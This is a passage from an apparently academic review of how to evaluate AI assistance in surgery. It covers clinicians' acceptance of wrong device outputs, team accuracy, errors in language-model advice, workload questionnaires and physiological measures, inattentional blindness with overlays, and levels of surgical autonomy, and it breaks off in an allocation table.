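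Signal detection theory puts this more exactly. It separates how well people can tell two things apart, called d′ ("d prime"), from how readily they say yes, called the criterion, c. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Let a be the share of correct outputs that clinicians accept and b the wrong acceptance rate:

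d′ = z(a) − z(b) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

c = −½ [z(a) + z(b)] = −½ (0.74 + 0.27) = −0.50

A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. At 0.47, a surgeon who saw a correct overlay and a wrong one side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A criterion of zero means that people lean neither towards accepting outputs nor towards rejecting them, and a negative criterion means that they lean towards accepting.

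Both numbers are rough. Even if all 231 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from about 0.1 to 0.8, and clustering by surgeon and frame should widen it. Pooling also understates surgeons' individual d′ when they differ in how trusting they are. For example, a surgeon who accepts 98% of correct outputs and 84% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1, as does one who accepts 50% and 16%. Their pooled rates, 74% and 50%, give a d′ of only 0.64. A full analysis would estimate d′ and c for each surgeon.

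A lean towards accepting is not necessarily a mistake. If a device is right 90% of the time and the surgeon can barely spot its errors, accepting nearly everything produces the fewest errors. What makes caution worthwhile is the difference in harm. Let p be the share of the device's outputs that are correct, and suppose that accepting a wrong output does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The best criterion is then

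c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

With p at 0.90 and d′ at 0.47, the surgeons' criterion of −0.50 would be optimal if accepting a wrong output were about 7 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one (k ≈ 7). A needless rejection may add a minute of dissection, while a wrong cut may injure the patient's bile duct, so for some frames k is probably far higher than 7 and the surgeons were too ready to accept. They may have been too cautious when the line ran through harmless fat.

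### From acceptance rates to team accuracy

Acceptance rates matter because of their effect on the final decision, and a short formula connects the two. A clinician who accepts a correct output is right, and one who accepts a wrong output is wrong. After a rejection, the result depends on the clinician's own answer. Let u1 be the chance that this answer is right after the clinician rejects a correct output, and u0 the chance that it is right after the clinician rejects a wrong one. Then

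team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)u1] + (1 − p)(1 − b)u0

The first term covers cases where the device is right, and the second covers cases where it is wrong. The table starts from Morais and colleagues' acceptance rates and assumes the device is right 90% of the time. The values of u1 and u0 are also assumptions, with u1 at 0.8 throughout.

| Situation | p | a | b | u0 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
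| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.769 | 0.606 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Engineers halve the device's errors | 0.95 | 0.769 | 0.606 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Surgeons recognise more errors | 0.90 | 0.769 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Surgeons become more suspicious of everything | 0.90 | 0.354 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Starting point, with harder cases behind the errors | 0.90 | 0.769 | 0.606 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Surgeons recognise more errors, with harder cases behind them | 0.90 | 0.769 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

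At the starting point, the team's accuracy is 0.89, slightly below the device's 0.90 alone. Rejecting wrong outputs adds about 3 points to the team's accuracy, but rejecting correct ones removes about 4. Halving the device's errors would raise the team's accuracy by about 3 points, and so would cutting the wrong acceptance rate to 0.20. A hospital that cannot change the device might therefore gain as much from helping surgeons recognise its errors as from waiting for a version that makes half as many.

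The gain depends on how the surgeons reduce their acceptance of wrong outputs to 0.20. If they still accept 76.9% of correct outputs, their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (d′) has to rise from 0.47 to about 1.6. If d′ stays at 0.47 and they only become more cautious, which could happen if they are told to be careful, they accept just 35% of correct outputs and the team's accuracy falls to 0.85.

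In practice u0 is probably below 0.8, because the device and the surgeon tend to struggle with the same patients. Cosma and colleagues list inflammation, scarring, bleeding, smoke and unusual anatomy among the things that distort a surgeon's view during gallbladder removal, and several of these also worsen a device's performance. Recognising a wrong label also doesn't tell the surgeon where the duct is. With u0 at 0.5, the benefit of reducing the wrong acceptance rate to 0.20 falls from about 3 points to 2.

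The value of u1 needs the same scrutiny, since a surgeon who rejects a correct output already disagrees with the right answer. In a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a structure is the bile duct, a clinician who rejects a correct answer is always wrong (u1 = 0) and one who rejects a wrong answer is always right (u0 = 1). With these values, Morais and colleagues' acceptance rates and a device that is right 90% of the time, team accuracy would be 73%. Researchers can avoid guessing u1 and u0 by asking for the clinician's own answer after every rejection.

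### Following the device or making the same mistake

To measure how often a device misleads clinicians, researchers need to record each clinician's answer before the output appears, and then count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. The rate at which clinicians accept wrong outputs is not enough, because a surgeon who accepts a badly placed incision line might have drawn the same line without help.

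The resulting figures look much smaller than 60.6%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) studied 28 pathology experts outside the operating room. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first independently and then with AI support. Their performance improved overall, but they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar, older result for a computerised diagnostic system, where clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. These rates leave out clinicians who were wrong from the start. They may also include cases in which the device was right, which would lower them further. The gap between these rates and 60.6% therefore doesn't show that pathologists are more vigilant than surgeons.

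A third way of counting is to measure what share of the errors that remain with the device switched on come from automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues, again outside the operating room, in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. Only 3.6% of judgements were still wrong, so automation bias caused errors in about 1.6% of all judgements. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing a large gain in accuracy or as showing that automation bias caused nearly half of the remaining errors.

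Accepting and rejecting are also too coarse for some decisions. A surgeon may move a planned cut partway towards a wrong overlay, which a yes-or-no record would miss. Researchers can measure the movement as the weight of advice:

w = (final answer − first answer) / (device's answer − first answer)

If a surgeon first plans to cut 10 mm from the pancreas, the overlay suggests 2 mm, and the surgeon settles on 6 mm, the surgeon has moved halfway towards the suggestion, so w is 0.5. Aubreville used a statistical model of this kind and found that the experts' estimates moved moderately towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the consequences worse. Counting only overturned judgements would have missed this effect. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it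 more, so high reported confidence in a trial is not a sign that surgeons checked the output.

### Plausible advice in cardiac surgery

One wrong sentence among many correct ones in written advice may be harder to notice than an overlay error, which is at least visible on the patient's anatomy. Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, examined whether senior surgeons notice such errors in writing. Three cardiac surgeons wrote 15 difficult cases with reference answers, and five language models answered the cases. Five other senior surgeons, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated every answer yes or no on ten criteria, such as patient safety and freedom from invented facts. They then read the reference answers and could change their ratings.

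Most of the surgeons' changes to the ratings corrected excessive approval. The surgeons changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no, which Leon and colleagues call overacceptance, and 2.59% from no to yes, which they call underrecognition. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, the figures were 10.16% and 3.68%.

The case with the most overacceptance involved a patient who needed a ring to repair the mitral valve. The five models had to choose its size from ultrasound measurements, and four recommended 30 to 32 mm. The reference answer was 36 to 38 mm, and a ring that is too small can block the flow of blood out of the heart. The models explained their sizing step by step and used the right anatomical terms, so the answer looked careful. Another case involved a patient who deteriorated after a Fontan procedure, which sends blood from the veins to the lungs without a pumping chamber.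 The patient needed more fluid, but GPT-4, in an otherwise largely correct analysis, recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid and could have caused the circulation to collapse.

The percentages above count changed ratings as a share of all ratings, including those of good answers, so they aren't wrong acceptance rates. The published figures for patient safety allow a closer approximation. After reading the reference answers, the surgeons failed 49.3% of the models' answers on safety. They had initially passed some of these, which made up 9.46% of all answers. This means they had initially passed about 19% of the answers they finally judged unsafe. By the same calculation, they had initially failed about 11% of the answers they finally judged safe.

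This distinction also affects the comparison between models. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted for medicine, had the highest overacceptance (9.46%), and OpenAI's o1 had the lowest (6.49%). But the medical model also gave the worst answers, with a median score of 0.52 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for o1. Surgeons see more errors from a less accurate model, so its overacceptance can be higher even if they read every answer equally carefully.

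Leon and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-organised writing made the surgeons less vigilant. The examples fit that explanation, but the study did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones that contained the same errors. The reference answers may also have swayed the surgeons, much as an AI's advice would. Agreement among the five raters was barely better than chance at first (kappa 0.08) and remained low afterwards (0.13), so it is less certain that an answer was wrong than that an overlay marked the wrong duct. The surgeons were also grading answers rather than treating patients, and newer models have since replaced the ones that produced those answers.

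### Plain errors and out-of-scope cases

The wrong acceptance rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer* evaluated an overlay that marks the soft tissue surgeons can safely cut through. The overlay coloured something it shouldn't have in 52.6% of images. These errors were mostly on surgical instruments or in places where the tissue was clearly absent, and the surgeons who reviewed the images judged that most would not affect their work. A trial that planted only such errors would report a wrong acceptance rate near zero, while one that planted only cuts placed a few millimetres too deep might report a very high rate. Researchers should draw the planted errors from the device's real mistakes and report subtle and obvious ones separately.

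Out-of-scope outputs need their own group of cases, because clinicians have to recognise a different problem. A surgeon can spot a plain error by seeing that the line is in the wrong place on familiar anatomy, but to recognise an out-of-scope output, they have to realise that an earlier operation, a rare variant of the bile ducts or a pool of blood makes this case unlike any the device's makers tested. The output may still be correct by luck, and a surgeon who accepts it would then be scored as right without having noticed the problem. Researchers should therefore also ask surgeons whether the device is suitable for this patient.

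*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* gives hypothetical examples of how easily clinicians can use a device outside its scope. In one, a surgeon applies a risk score validated for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma case. In another, a certified user runs a tool made for Crohn's disease on a patient with ulcerative colitis, a related bowel disease. The device could be working as designed in both cases.

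Ishibayashi and colleagues scored their stomach-surgery model on its own, using 30 frames from 13 operations. They excluded some of the hardest views, which were distant or blurred by smoke, bleeding or stains. This was reasonable because experts couldn't outline an artery they couldn't see, but the score doesn't apply to the moments when a surgeon has lost sight of the artery.

A test with out-of-scope cases has to measure two things: how often the device flags them, and how often the clinician notices when it doesn't. Let f be the share of wrong out-of-scope outputs that the device flags. The share that clinicians accept is then

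f × (acceptance when flagged) + (1 − f) × (acceptance when unflagged)

Suppose clinicians accept 60% of wrong out-of-scope outputs from a device that never flags anything. A new version flags 30% of these outputs, and clinicians accept only 20% of the flagged ones. If they still accepted 60% of the unflagged ones, overall acceptance would fall to 48%. But clinicians may come to treat a missing flag as reassurance. If they now accept 77% of the unflagged outputs, overall acceptance returns to about 60%, even though a test of the flag alone would still show an improvement.

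Designing a useful flag is also difficult, because a flag that detects poor input may not predict errors in the output. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) describes software that turns ultrasound taken during brain tumour surgery into a synthetic MRI scan, which is easier for surgeons to read. Its developers built a flag for areas where the ultrasound carries little signal, such as acoustic shadows. The flag did not predict how large the errors in the synthetic scan would be, so they left it off the surgeon's display. They kept a separate confidence estimate that they had checked against actual errors, and the display marks areas of low confidence in red.

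### From still frames to a real operation

Nearly a third of the overlays in Morais and colleagues' experiment were wrong. A device that erred this often would probably never reach an operating room. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same objection to a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A high error rate gives researchers enough errors to count, but participants who notice several bad overlays in the first few frames may start checking every one. Surgeons who have watched a device get 200 cases right have less reason to check the next. In actual use, the wrong acceptance rate could therefore be higher than 60.6%, and the wrong rejection rate lower.

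The overall score also depends on the share of wrong overlays, even if the surgeons behave identically. The surgeons responded appropriately 65.4% of the time when about 31% of overlays were wrong. If 10% had been wrong and the surgeons had accepted correct and wrong overlays at the same rates as before, the figure would have been 73%. Comparisons between trials should therefore use the wrong acceptance and wrong rejection rates. Researchers could also run the same test at two error rates, say 5% and 30%, to see how much the surgeons' behaviour depends on how many errors they expect.

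Still frames could make errors either harder or easier to recognise than they would be during an operation. A surgeon who doubts the anatomy during an operation usually pulls the tissue aside, moves the camera and looks again, none of which is possible with a frame. But someone judging a frame has nothing else to do, while an operating surgeon is also handling instruments and talking to colleagues.

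Some errors also appear only in live use. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* reports the first use of an anatomy overlay during pituitary operations, in six of eight planned cases. The staff criticised its accuracy at the carotid arteries, which a surgeon must not injure, and noted that the overlay became distorted or hidden when an instrument entered the view. Their median trust in the system was moderate, at 4.3 out of 7. That may be suitable for an overlay with known faults, but the score doesn't measure whether the staff doubted the overlay when it was wrong.

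Every rejection is ambiguous in the same way, because a surgeon may reject an overlay when the line crosses an artery or simply because they dislike overlays. A high d′ suggests that the surgeon can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, while a d′ near zero with many rejections suggests general distrust. Researchers can learn more by asking the surgeon to mark where the output is wrong and scoring that mark. They should also allow a third response, "check first". *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised video review, notes that suspicion followed by inspection may be safe behaviour in a real operation, though a simple scoring scheme would count it as a false alarm.

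### Warnings, uncertainty displays and training

Developers often propose to show the surgeon how certain the device is. *FASL-Seg* (2025), which describes an overlay for anatomy and instruments, warns that surgeons may come to trust accurate overlays too much. Its developers plan to mark uncertain areas in future clinical tests, let surgeons switch the overlay off with a foot pedal, and log how surgeons use it. Those logs would be useful, but the plan does not show that surgeons will recognise more errors.

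An experiment in radiotherapy planning, outside the operating room, suggests how such a display could backfire. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) studied four experienced radiation oncologists correcting a device's outlines for prostate cancer treatment. They worked faster when they could see a map of the device's uncertainty, and they tended not to edit areas where the uncertainty looked low. The outlines changed little. The oncologists used the map in the second of two steps, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

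Surgeons can reasonably leave the low-uncertainty areas alone if the device is usually right there. But if the device sometimes marks wrong outputs as certain, the map draws attention away from the most dangerous errors. A trial of an uncertainty display should deliberately include wrong outputs of both kinds, those marked certain and those marked uncertain, and report the wrong acceptance rate for each, because an average over both could improve even if surgeons became worse at catching the errors marked certain.

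Another approach is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would reduce automation bias in their knee experiment by 41.7%. Since the bias affected about 1.6% of judgements, the reduction would be roughly 0.7 percentage points, minus any errors clinicians made because the software withheld a correct output. Clinicians who get used to a filter may also check the remaining outputs less.

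Training could avoid some of these problems because it changes what the surgeon knows without changing the display. The SAGES paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* recommends certified training on each system's known failure modes and performance limits, and product guardrails that restrict use to suitable patients. To test such training, researchers could teach half of a group of surgeons where an overlay tends to fail, then give everyone the same mix of correct and wrong outputs, including failures that the course did not cover. If d′ is higher in the trained group, those surgeons have learned to recognise errors, but if only the criterion differs, the course has made them more suspicious and they will reject more correct outputs as well.

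## Workload and attention during the operation

Recognising a wrong output takes attention, and a surgeon who is controlling a bleed may have none to spare for checking an overlay. A device may free some attention by taking over part of the work, or use it up by adding something else to watch. Researchers usually assess this by giving the clinician a questionnaire after the operation.

### How the questionnaires work

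The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1988, according to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024). The clinician rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. For performance, 0 means complete success and 100 means failure, so a higher number means a heavier load on all six scales.

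In the original version, the clinician also weights the scales. They look at all 15 possible pairs and choose from each pair the scale that mattered more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5:

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose a surgeon rates mental demand 70, physical demand 20, temporal demand 60, performance 30, effort 50 and frustration 40, and the weights in the same order are 5, 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The weighted score is (350 + 0 + 240 + 90 + 100 + 40) / 15 = 54.7. The unweighted score, often called the raw score, is the average of the six ratings, 45.

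The weights can matter as much as the ratings. If the same surgeon had put physical demand first and mental demand last, with weights of 0, 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score would have been 35.3. Two arms of a trial can therefore have different weighted scores even when their ratings are the same. *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load* compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery. Performance and effort carried the most weight in the keyhole group, while mental demand weighed more in the robotic group. Raw scores avoid this problem, but they give equal weight to scales the clinician considers irrelevant. Publishing all six ratings lets readers check for both problems.

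The surgical version, SURG-TLX, keeps the three demand scales and replaces the other three with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. The distraction scale is useful for testing devices. *Evaluation of a remote-controlled laparoscopic camera holder for basic laparoscopic skills acquisition* compared beginners who used a remote-controlled camera holder with beginners who had a human assistant. Distraction averaged 10.8 with the holder and 29.0 with the assistant, though the analysis included only 22 people's answers. Total workload, the sum of the six scales, was 170.7 with the holder and 195.8 with the assistant. Dividing by six gives 28.4 and 32.6, which are easier to compare with other studies.

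Researchers also differ on the direction of the performance scale. *Time neutrality and reduced ecological burden*, a study of robotic knee replacement, used scales from −10 to +10 on which a higher performance rating meant greater satisfaction. Averaging such a rating with the other five without reversing it would make successful surgeons' workload appear higher than it was. In the example above, recording the surgeon's performance as 70% success instead of 30% failure would raise the raw score from 45 to 51.7.

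A single score given afterwards also has to cover the whole operation, even if it included two calm hours and five frightening minutes. *Reduced workload demand with handheld robotic‐assisted revision knee arthroplasty* warns that recall and familiarity with the device can both affect the score.

### A live deployment without a comparison

In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an overlay during keyhole stomach removals in 15 consecutive patients. The software ran on a laptop and outlined seven organs and 11 kinds of instrument or surgical supply, and the surgeon could choose which to display. After each operation, the chief surgeon filled in the NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

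The raw workload score averaged 26.72 (standard deviation 6.51) and usability averaged 78.33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system did not substantially increase cognitive burden, but they didn't measure workload in similar operations without the overlay, so they can't tell whether the overlay raised or lowered it.

Scores from other hospitals can't fill this gap. *Examining workload variations among different surgical team roles, specialties, and techniques* (Totonchilar, Aarabi and colleagues, 2024) reports SURG-TLX scores collected after 76 operations in eight Iranian teaching hospitals. The average for minimally invasive surgery was 26.71, almost exactly the figure from the stomach operations. The match is a coincidence, since the questionnaire was different and nurses and anaesthetists answered it as well as surgeons. Average scores for individual procedures ranged from 8.7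 for circumcision to 55.3 for the removal of a lung, so the type of operation can easily affect scores more than a device does.

A general benchmark is no better. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites a meta-analysis of over 200 studies in which the middle half of NASA-TLX scores in medical studies lay between 39 and 61. A score of 26.72 is low by that standard, but an experienced surgeon doing a planned operation might score low with or without an overlay. *Early applications of apple vision pro in clinical medicine and medical education* similarly takes an average score of 22.3 across 41 operations as a sign that a headset imposes no excessive burden.

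Leaving out a comparison without the device can also make the device look worse than it is. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-4 chatbot increased cognitive load for 12 specialists managing a simulated diabetic emergency outside the operating room. The specialists complained of having to filter and verify wordy advice at the busiest moments, but the study used no workload scale and had no group working without the chatbot.

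Zhang and colleagues could test this by randomly assigning operations to have the overlay on or off. If scores vary as much as they did in the 15 patients, about 27 operations in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That assumes the operations are independent, so a trial with only a few surgeons would need more operations.

### Automated cameras and augmented reality

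In robotic surgery, the surgeon normally has to stop moving the instruments to move the camera. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues (2021) used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to test software that moves the camera by following the instruments. Ten urologists each built a replacement bladder from pig bowel twice, once with the automated camera and once moving the camera themselves, in random order.

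The urologists spent significantly less time with an instrument out of view when the camera was automated (p = 0.022). Total time barely changed, at 33 minutes against 34. The average usability score was about 73, above the usual threshold of 68, but it was 91 among residents and 57 among the most senior surgeons.

None of these figures measures workload. The software was built to keep the instruments in view, so that result shows that the camera worked, but a surgeon could still find it tiring to have the view move by itself. The urologists rated usability only for the automated camera, although each had just used both. A NASA-TLX after each attempt would have allowed a direct comparison of workload.

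Other studies of automated cameras did measure workload, with mixed results. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists experiments on the same research robot in which automatic camera control lowered NASA-TLX scores. In the pilot study for *AutoCam* (2025), which added a second, self-moving camera, six participants reported less physical and temporal demand but more frustration. None of the differences was statistically significant, as expected with so few participants.

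The best evidence from live surgery concerns a simpler device. Wijsman, Molenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*, randomly assigned 30 keyhole operations to either a robotic camera holder steered by the surgeon or an assistant holding the camera. Assistants' ratings of mental effort averaged 28.8 with the robot and 53.3 without it, while surgeons' ratings averaged 49.7 with it and 43.2 without it. Wijsman and colleagues conclude that the surgeon's workload was unaffected, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in surgeons' ratings runs from about 8 points lower with the robot to 21 points higher. Surgeons using the robot had to steer the camera themselves, and the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful increase in their mental effort.

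A more recent controlled study tested augmented reality, which adds computer-generated information to the user's view, in simulated cardiac arrests outside the operating room. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork* compared nine teams using the system with nine using a printed pocket card. Team leaders using the system rated mental demand 27.9 points lower (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 45.8) and frustration 38.3 points lower than those using the card, but physical demand 10.4 points higher. Averaging all six workload scales would give a fall of roughly 15 points and hide the increase in physical demand. Four of the nine leaders using the system were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the nine using the card, so part of the benefit may be due to differences between the leaders.

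### Measuring workload as it changes

Questionnaires can't show the minute at which a surgeon became overloaded. For that, researchers need a measure they can take during the work itself.

| Measure | What it detects | What disturbs it in an operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time on a secondary task | Spare capacity at that moment | Alarms mask the signal; the clinician drops the extra task in a crisis |
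| Eye tracking | Where the clinician looks, and for how long | Magnifying glasses, head movement, a microscope or console eyepiece |
| Pupil size | Mental effort, within seconds | Changes in light; anxiety, stress and fatigue |
| Heart rate and its variability | Physical and emotional arousal | Standing, pulling on tissue, caffeine, some medicines |
| Brain activity, from electrodes on the scalp | Changes in brain rhythms that accompany effort | Jaw and neck muscles, movement, electrical cutting tools |

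A secondary task is a small extra job, such as pressing a pedal whenever a light comes on. The clinician is told to put the patient first, so slow responses suggest that the main task leaves little capacity over. Researchers express the slowing as a dual-task cost:

cost = (reaction time while operating − reaction time at rest) / reaction time at rest

If a surgeon takes 400 milliseconds to respond to a signal at rest, 600 while operating unassisted and 500 while operating with a device, the device reduces the slowdown from 50% to 25%. Researchers also have to count missed signals, because a surgeon who responds only during quiet moments will have a fast average response time. *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists* used mental arithmetic as the extra task while anaesthetists put a simulated patient to sleep. A simulator is the right place for this because the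 extra task takes attention away from the patient.

Pupils widen with mental effort but narrow in brighter light. An overlay that brightens the screen will therefore make the surgeon's pupils smaller, which could be mistaken for a drop in workload. Researchers can check for this effect by showing an overlay with the same colours and brightness but no useful information. *Correlative Evaluation of Mental and Physical Workload of Laparoscopic Surgeons* found that pupil size tracked mental workload across the phases of a gallbladder removal, but it lists anxiety, stress and fatigue among the other influences on pupil size.

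Blink rate is hard to interpret on its own. In *Telestration with augmented reality improves surgical performance through gaze guidance*, trainees blinked less and reported less workload on a questionnaire when an instructor guided them with augmented reality instead of speech. The paper treats less blinking as a sign of lower workload. But people also blink less when they have to look closely at something, so without the questionnaire, the lower blink rate could have meant higher workload.

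Sharma and Krüger (2025), in *Unraveling the Connection*, propose combining brain, heart, muscle and eye signals so that a surgical robot could offer more help when the surgeon is overloaded. Combining signals helps if they fail for different reasons, but stress affects several of them at once. A difficult patient may also stress the surgeon while the device is making the work easier.

### When lower workload means less attention

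A lower workload score can be good or bad for the patient. A surgeon who no longer has to search for an artery may use the spare capacity to watch for bleeding. An anaesthetist whose pump adjusts itself may stop watching closely because there is so little to do, a condition known as underload. Both would report a lower workload. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by staging an unexpected event and seeing who notices.

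Suppose two devices each lower the average NASA-TLX score from 45 to 35, so they look equal on the questionnaire alone. Suppose also that 70% of surgeons notice a swab left at the edge of the picture when working without a device, 80% notice it with the first device, and 40% with the second. The first device has probably freed attention for the patient, while surgeons using the second are paying less attention to the rest of the picture.

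Overlays can make surgeons miss much more. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model head. The model also contained a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve, which participants had not been told about. With a standard view, 12 of 17 participants noticed at least one of these. With an overlay outlining the anatomy, only 1 of 15 did, but this group steered more accurately, so a trial that measured only navigation would have favored the overlay.

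The overlay may not be the only cause of these misses. In a study by Marcus and colleagues, 9 of 10 novices without guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with 2 to 4 of 10 in each group with guidance, including one that saw the guidance on a separate screen rather than over the anatomy. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues varied overlay and workload separately, using a video of an operation. The overlay made little difference to whether participants noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, but only 3 of 39 people who had to count instrument movements noticed it, compared with 16 of 34 who just watched. Overload could therefore plausibly explain some of the misses in the earlier experiments, where participants had to manage the guidance equipment as well as look at it. However, watching a video is much easier than operating, so this result doesn't show that overlays are safe in live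 surgery.

An overlay may also redirect attention without changing the total amount. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised video review, found that highlighting helped surgeons recognise injuries to the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, but made no significant difference for the pancreas. The paper suggests that the colour may have worked by drawing the eye to the structure. If so, researchers should also place unexpected events well away from anything highlighted. More misses in those areas would suggest that the overlay is responsible, while an increase in misses everywhere as a quiet operation goes on would suggest underload.

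These tests need many participants because each person can be surprised only once. Hults and colleagues point out that anyone who has noticed one odd object, or has been asked about one, will look for the next. They therefore count only the first event as a test of noticing the unexpected, and require that the main task can be done without noticing it. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of surgeons who notice the event would take about 42 surgeons in each arm, each contributing one yes-or-no result.

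Researchers also have to ask participants what they saw, because eye tracking shows only where they looked. In a radiology experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, 20 of 24 radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, and more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

Expected events are easier to test than unexpected ones because they can be repeated. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), a study from outside medicine, 16 people did a monitoring task while controlling a robotic arm. Their raw NASA-TLX workload scores were 18.3 when they steered partly by gaze and 32.5 when they used a joystick, and the monitoring task slowed them down less when they used gaze. In an operating room, the anaesthetist might have to report a series of small changes in blood pressure. Good results would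 show that the anaesthetist can share attention between known tasks, but not that they would notice an unexpected event such as a disconnected tube.

### The rest of the team

The assistants in Wijsman and colleagues' trial gained most from the robotic camera holder, and ratings from the surgeon alone would have shown no benefit. A surgeon's ratings can also miss extra work for others, such as a nurse switching an overlay's colours on and off at the surgeon's request. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings only from the chief surgeon.

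Workload is uneven even without a new device. In Totonchilar and colleagues' 409 questionnaires, staff who both handed over instruments and fetched supplies during heart operations reported the highest workload. Senior anaesthetists reported the lowest workload, and trainee anaesthetists reported the most distraction. One more alert from a device may therefore disrupt a trainee anaesthetist more than it would someone else.

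Averaging the team's scores hides such shifts. Suppose a device lowers the surgeon's score from 50 to 40 and raises the nurse's from 45 to 60, while the assistant and the anaesthetist stay at 30. The team average rises only from 38.75 to 40. But the nurse's score is now above the range of 50 to 55, beyond which errors may become more common, according to research that Totonchilar and colleagues cite. This threshold is disputed, so it is safer to report each role's change than to count the people who exceed it.

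Hospitals can detect these changes by measuring everyone's workload before a new device arrives. In *Subjective workload in operating room team members during robotic hernia procedures*, Remulla, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to record baseline scores for operating-room staff using the da Vinci robot, so that hospitals could compare them with scores on newer robots. The same people need to answer each time. In the knee-replacement study, surgeons and nurses could choose whether to fill in the questionnaire after each operation, and the busiest person may be the least likely to do so.

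## Dividing tasks between clinician and device

When a device takes over a job, part of the work often moves to someone else, as the camera work did in Wijsman and colleagues' trial. Evaluators therefore need to record who does what. For each step of an operation, they can name the person or device that collects the information, interprets it, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, uses a similar scheme. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists that scheme's four functions as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it.

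### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually reduce the division of tasks to one number, the level of autonomy, which grades how much of a task the device performs without the clinician's direct control. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, describe a six-level scale from a 2017 editorial, which borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. At level 0, the robot only copies the surgeon's movements. At level 1, it guides the surgeon's hand or adds information to the view, but never takes control. A level 2 robot carries out one task by itself but cannot change the plan. A level 3 robot can adjust the plan and choose the next task, and a level 4 robot can draw up the plan as well as carry it out. Level 5 is full autonomy, for which Attanasio and colleagues found no relevant examples in surgery.

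The same level of autonomy can cover very different divisions of work. An overlay that the surgeon can ignore is level 1, and so is a robot arm that resists when the surgeon's hand strays. The division also changes during an operation. A robot might copy the surgeon's movements for two hours and then spend five minutes placing a row of stitches by itself. Its makers could call it a level 2 robot, although the surgeon did nearly all the work.

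Nagy and Haidegger add two more scales, one for the difficulty of the surroundings and one for the difficulty of the task. These distinguish a robot that moves rings between pegs on a training board from one that stitches bowel in a living animal, even if both are level 2, but they still don't specify who checks the stitches.

### One step under three arrangements

An allocation table fills this gap. The one below covers a single step in removing a gallbladder: cutting the next strip of tissue that joins it to the liver. A gripper stretches the tissue by lifting the gallbladder, and an electrically heated hook (the cautery) cuts the tissue.

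| Function | Advice only | Shared control | Supervised automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Surgeon and device both use the camera image | Surgeon and device both use the camera image | Surgeon and device both use the camera image |
| Interpret | Device marks the tissue; surgeon compares the mark with the anatomy | Surgeon identifies the tissue; device estimates how tightly it is stretched | Device identifies the tissue and its tension |
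| Decide | Surgeon chooses the cut and the pull | Surgeon chooses the cut; device chooses the pull | Device chooses both, within an area the surgeon has approved |
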